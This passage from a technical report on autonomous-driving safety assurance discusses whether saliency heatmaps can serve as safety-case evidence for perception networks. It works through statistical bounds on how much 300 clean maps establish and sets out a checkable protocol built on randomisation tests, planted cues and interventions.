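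The scores depend on how the researchers read the standards. They took "cause" to mean what an intervention would reveal, and they acknowledge that other readings would give the methods more similar scores. They also scored Grad-CAM without running it, because it doesn't work on the driving model they used. Their own experiment shows that a method can produce a suitable type of output and still miss effects. They disturbed 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways, including fog, darkness and motion blur. The causal model, which had the best score, connected only three of the disturbances to changes in the planned path, whereas a direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven.

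Other rules also leave individual pieces of evidence open to argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, has developers build a safety case. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, manufacturers document their safety concept for an approval authority, which audits and tests it. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to cars mainly through existing vehicle-approval laws. Its duties for high-risk systems, including transparency, don't apply to cars directly, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws.

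### Proposals to use heatmaps as evidence

The largest effort to include heatmaps in a safety argument for driving was part of KI Absicherung, a German project that began in 2019 and used pedestrian detection as its example. Volkswagen led the project, with car makers, suppliers and research institutes as partners. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) outlines how the partners planned to test a network with various methods, turn the results into metrics, use the metrics as evidence in a safety argument, and build an assurance case for one operational design domain.

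As part of the project, the engineering company umlaut aimed to make heatmaps fast enough to compute while driving, so that software could detect unusual maps and raise an alarm. It also aimed to compute a score from heatmaps for checking a network before release. According to the science news service idw, the project produced an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument, but this does not mean the industry agreed that heatmap scores are good evidence.

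Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations of end-to-end driving can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust, which is reasonable when the aim is to find faults. Borg and colleagues go further and propose Grad-CAM as support for compliance. An expert group appointed by the EU published a self-assessment checklist with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and Borg and colleagues argue that heatmaps could help a company meet five of them, including human oversight, robustness and transparency. A heatmap gives a person something to inspect, but a company could satisfy a checklist item this way even with guided backpropagation maps that do not depend on the model's final layers.

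Other proposals use heatmaps more narrowly, as input to a monitor that warns of failures. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reported better preliminary results than an earlier failure predictor, and ThirdEye later tested a similar idea more thoroughly. The safety case for such a monitor has to show how many failures the monitor predicts, how early, and how often it raises a false alarm, but it doesn't have to claim that the maps are faithful. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a monitor that contains a trained network needs its own safety argument.

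In a talk about machine-learning metrics, researchers on a driverless-train project, safe.trAIn (2025), raised the main objection to all these proposals when they asked, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" Safaei and colleagues describe their method of comparing real and simulated scenes as a "validation diagnostic rather than a standalone safety certificate" and limit their thresholds to the data they tested. A developer who adopts the same limits can use heatmaps to decide what to test next, without claiming that they show the model is safe.

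### What to do when a map looks wrong

Given the evidence so far, assessors can use a bad heatmap as grounds to investigate a release, or to block it until the investigation is finished, but they should not approve a release on the basis of a good heatmap alone.

Heatmaps that suggest a fault may be no more accurate than reassuring ones, but mistakes about them do less harm. A false alarm takes up some of the developer's time, whereas false reassurance can put a faulty car on the road.

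Heatmaps can highlight features that the model ignores, and these false alarms are common enough that the rule should account for them. In the planted-cue experiments, some maps highlighted a tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it. Borg and colleagues also saw bright areas far from the cyclist and the dog walker in pictures that their classifier labelled correctly. They suggest bias as a possible cause, but the heatmap method could equally have produced those areas.

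Suppose a sound model produces a suspicious-looking map for 2% of images. An inspection of 300 images would turn up about six suspicious maps on average, and the chance of finding none would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If one suspicious map were enough to reject a release, the company would reject nearly every sound model. Its engineers would soon learn to dismiss suspicious maps, including those that revealed real faults.

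A bad map should therefore lead to an intervention, and the result of the intervention should decide what happens to the release.

| Result of changing the highlighted feature | Decision |
|---|---|
| The output changes, and the feature is a wrong cue | Block the release and correct the model |
| The output changes, but the feature may be a sensible cue | Test whether the model still detects the person without it |
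| The output stays the same in many varied pictures | Close the alarm and record it as false |
| The edits are poor or the results are mixed | Keep the alarm open and list it in the safety case |

The second row is for features such as the stripes of a crossing. The third row needs some caution, because if the model needs only one of two cues, removing them one at a time won't change its output. When a heatmap highlights several areas, the tester should remove them together as well as separately.

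### What 300 clean maps establish

Suppose an assessor draws 300 images at random from the operational design domain and finds no fault in any of their maps. If a share *v* of all maps were visibly faulty, the chance of this result would be (1 − v)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *v* that makes this chance 5%:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of maps are visibly faulty. But a safety case needs a limit on *w*, the share of images in which the model relies on a wrong cue. If *d* is the chance that inspecting a map reveals such reliance when it is present, then v = d × w, and the limit becomes

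w ≤ 0.0099 / d

| Chance that inspection reveals a wrong cue | Upper bound on wrong reliance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | None |

The chance *d* depends on the method and the assessor. If half of the maps highlight the cue, and the assessor notices it in 60% of those, *d* is 30%. For a cue that no heatmap can locate, such as the lighting of the whole scene, *d* is zero, so the model could rely on the cue in every image and the assessor would still see 300 clean maps.

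Developers can only estimate *d*, which makes the bound looser. Suppose assessors find the planted cue in 15 of 50 test images. The estimate is 30%, but its 95% lower bound is about 19%. Using the lower bound raises the limit on wrong reliance to about 5%. Because either bound could be wrong, the confidence in this result is at least 90%, not 95%.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but frames from one drive share a street, the weather and often pedestrians. If 300 frames come from ten drives and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, they carry about as much information as ten images. Ten clean maps give an upper bound of 26%, even if inspection never misses a fault.

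### Comparing the bound with rates on the road

Hawkins's requirement lets the stop-sign detector miss 5% of frames, so a bound of 3.3% may look good enough. Each sign appears in many frames, so the detector can usually miss a few and still detect the sign. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 5% of frames would miss ten frames in a row about once in ten trillion attempts.

Misses with a common cause can affect every frame of the same sign. Suppose a detector relies on the pole beneath a stop sign, but one stop sign in 20 hangs from a wire instead. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector could get 95% of all frames right and still miss one sign in 20 entirely. Hawkins derives the requirement for single frames from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Wrong reliance is better compared with that rate of missed signs than with the single-frame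 requirement.

The same comparison for pedestrians shows how weak the bound is. Suppose a detector needs crossing stripes to detect people in 3.3% of encounters, and the stripes are missing in one in ten of those. It misses 0.33% of people for this reason alone. A fleet that meets 10,000 people in its path each day could miss 33 of them, unless another sensor or the emergency brake compensates. These numbers are invented, but 300 clean maps would not rule them out, given a 30% chance of noticing the fault in each affected map.

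An assessor would need about 30,000 clean maps to bring the bound down to one image in 10,000 if inspection never missed a fault, and about 100,000 if it revealed 30% of faults. Inspecting 100,000 maps at one minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours. At the same 30% detection rate, a bound of one image in a million would require about ten million maps. Software could inspect that many, but the developer would first have to measure how often it misses a wrong cue.

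When the developer knows which cue to test, interventions give stronger evidence than heatmaps from the same number of images. Suppose a tester takes 300 random images in which the detector finds a person on a crossing and erases the stripes with good edits, and the detector still finds every person. The detector then needs the stripes in at most about 1% of such images, and this bound needs no correction for cues that a heatmap might fail to show. The test gives no information about other cues, such as glare or parked bicycles. Heatmaps give weaker evidence about many possible cues, so a developer might use them to choose which interventions to run.

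### A protocol that an assessor can check

A developer who wants to include heatmaps in a safety case can follow a fixed procedure in which the heatmap method is chosen before anyone sees the maps. A method chosen afterwards may be the one whose maps happened to look best. If each of five methods independently had a 50% chance of producing clean-looking maps for a faulty model, the chance that at least one would do so is 97%.

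1. **Fix the method in advance.** The developer writes down the claim, the attribution method, the output it explains, and all settings, including the layer, the baseline and the colour scale. The plan also states how many images the assessors will inspect, what counts as an alarm and what result would fail the model.
2. **Run the randomisation checks on the actual model.** The tester runs the weight randomisation test from the top layer down, with signed scores and a record of the change in output, and compares the maps of two classes or two steering directions. A method that fails goes no further.
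3. **Measure the method with planted cues.** The developer carries out the kind of dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend, using models of the same architecture with and without a planted cue, and assessors who don't know which is which. The results give *d* and the rate of false alarms for each type of cue.
4. **Draw the images at random.** The sample should cover the whole operational design domain and treat each drive as one unit. It needs enough people away from crossings, in the dark and partly hidden.
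5. **Follow up with interventions.** The tester investigates every alarm by changing the highlighted feature. The tester also does this for a random selection of images with clean maps, using cues that are common in the training data.
6. **Record every failure.** The safety case lists false alarms, unresolved alarms, missed planted cues, rejected edits and any methods that the developer tried and abandoned.

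The third step takes the most computation because it requires training extra models. For a large driving model, a developer may be able to do only partial retraining, which leaves some doubt about whether the measured rates apply to the full model. Without this step, however, *d* is unknown, and the number of clean maps can't support any limit on wrong reliance. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, likewise covers how to evaluate an explanation method and what role explanations play in verification and validation.

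Interventions on images with clean maps can reveal real faults in the real model, which planted cues can't do. Suppose a tester erases the crossing from 100 pictures whose maps highlighted only the person, and the detector loses the person in 12 of them. The maps missed a fault, so the developer has to correct the model and lower the estimate of *d* for cues of that kind.

The assessor also needs access to the model. Developers can train models to produce reassuring maps, so an assessor who receives only the finished maps can't tell whether they were manipulated. With access, the assessor can choose some of the images, rerun the weight randomisation test and carry out a few interventions without warning.

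Retraining may change what the model relies on, so the developer has to repeat the randomisation checks, the inspection and the interventions for each release. The planted-cue results can carry over if the architecture, the training procedure and the type of data stay the same. If any of these changes, the developer has to redo the planted-cue tests as well.
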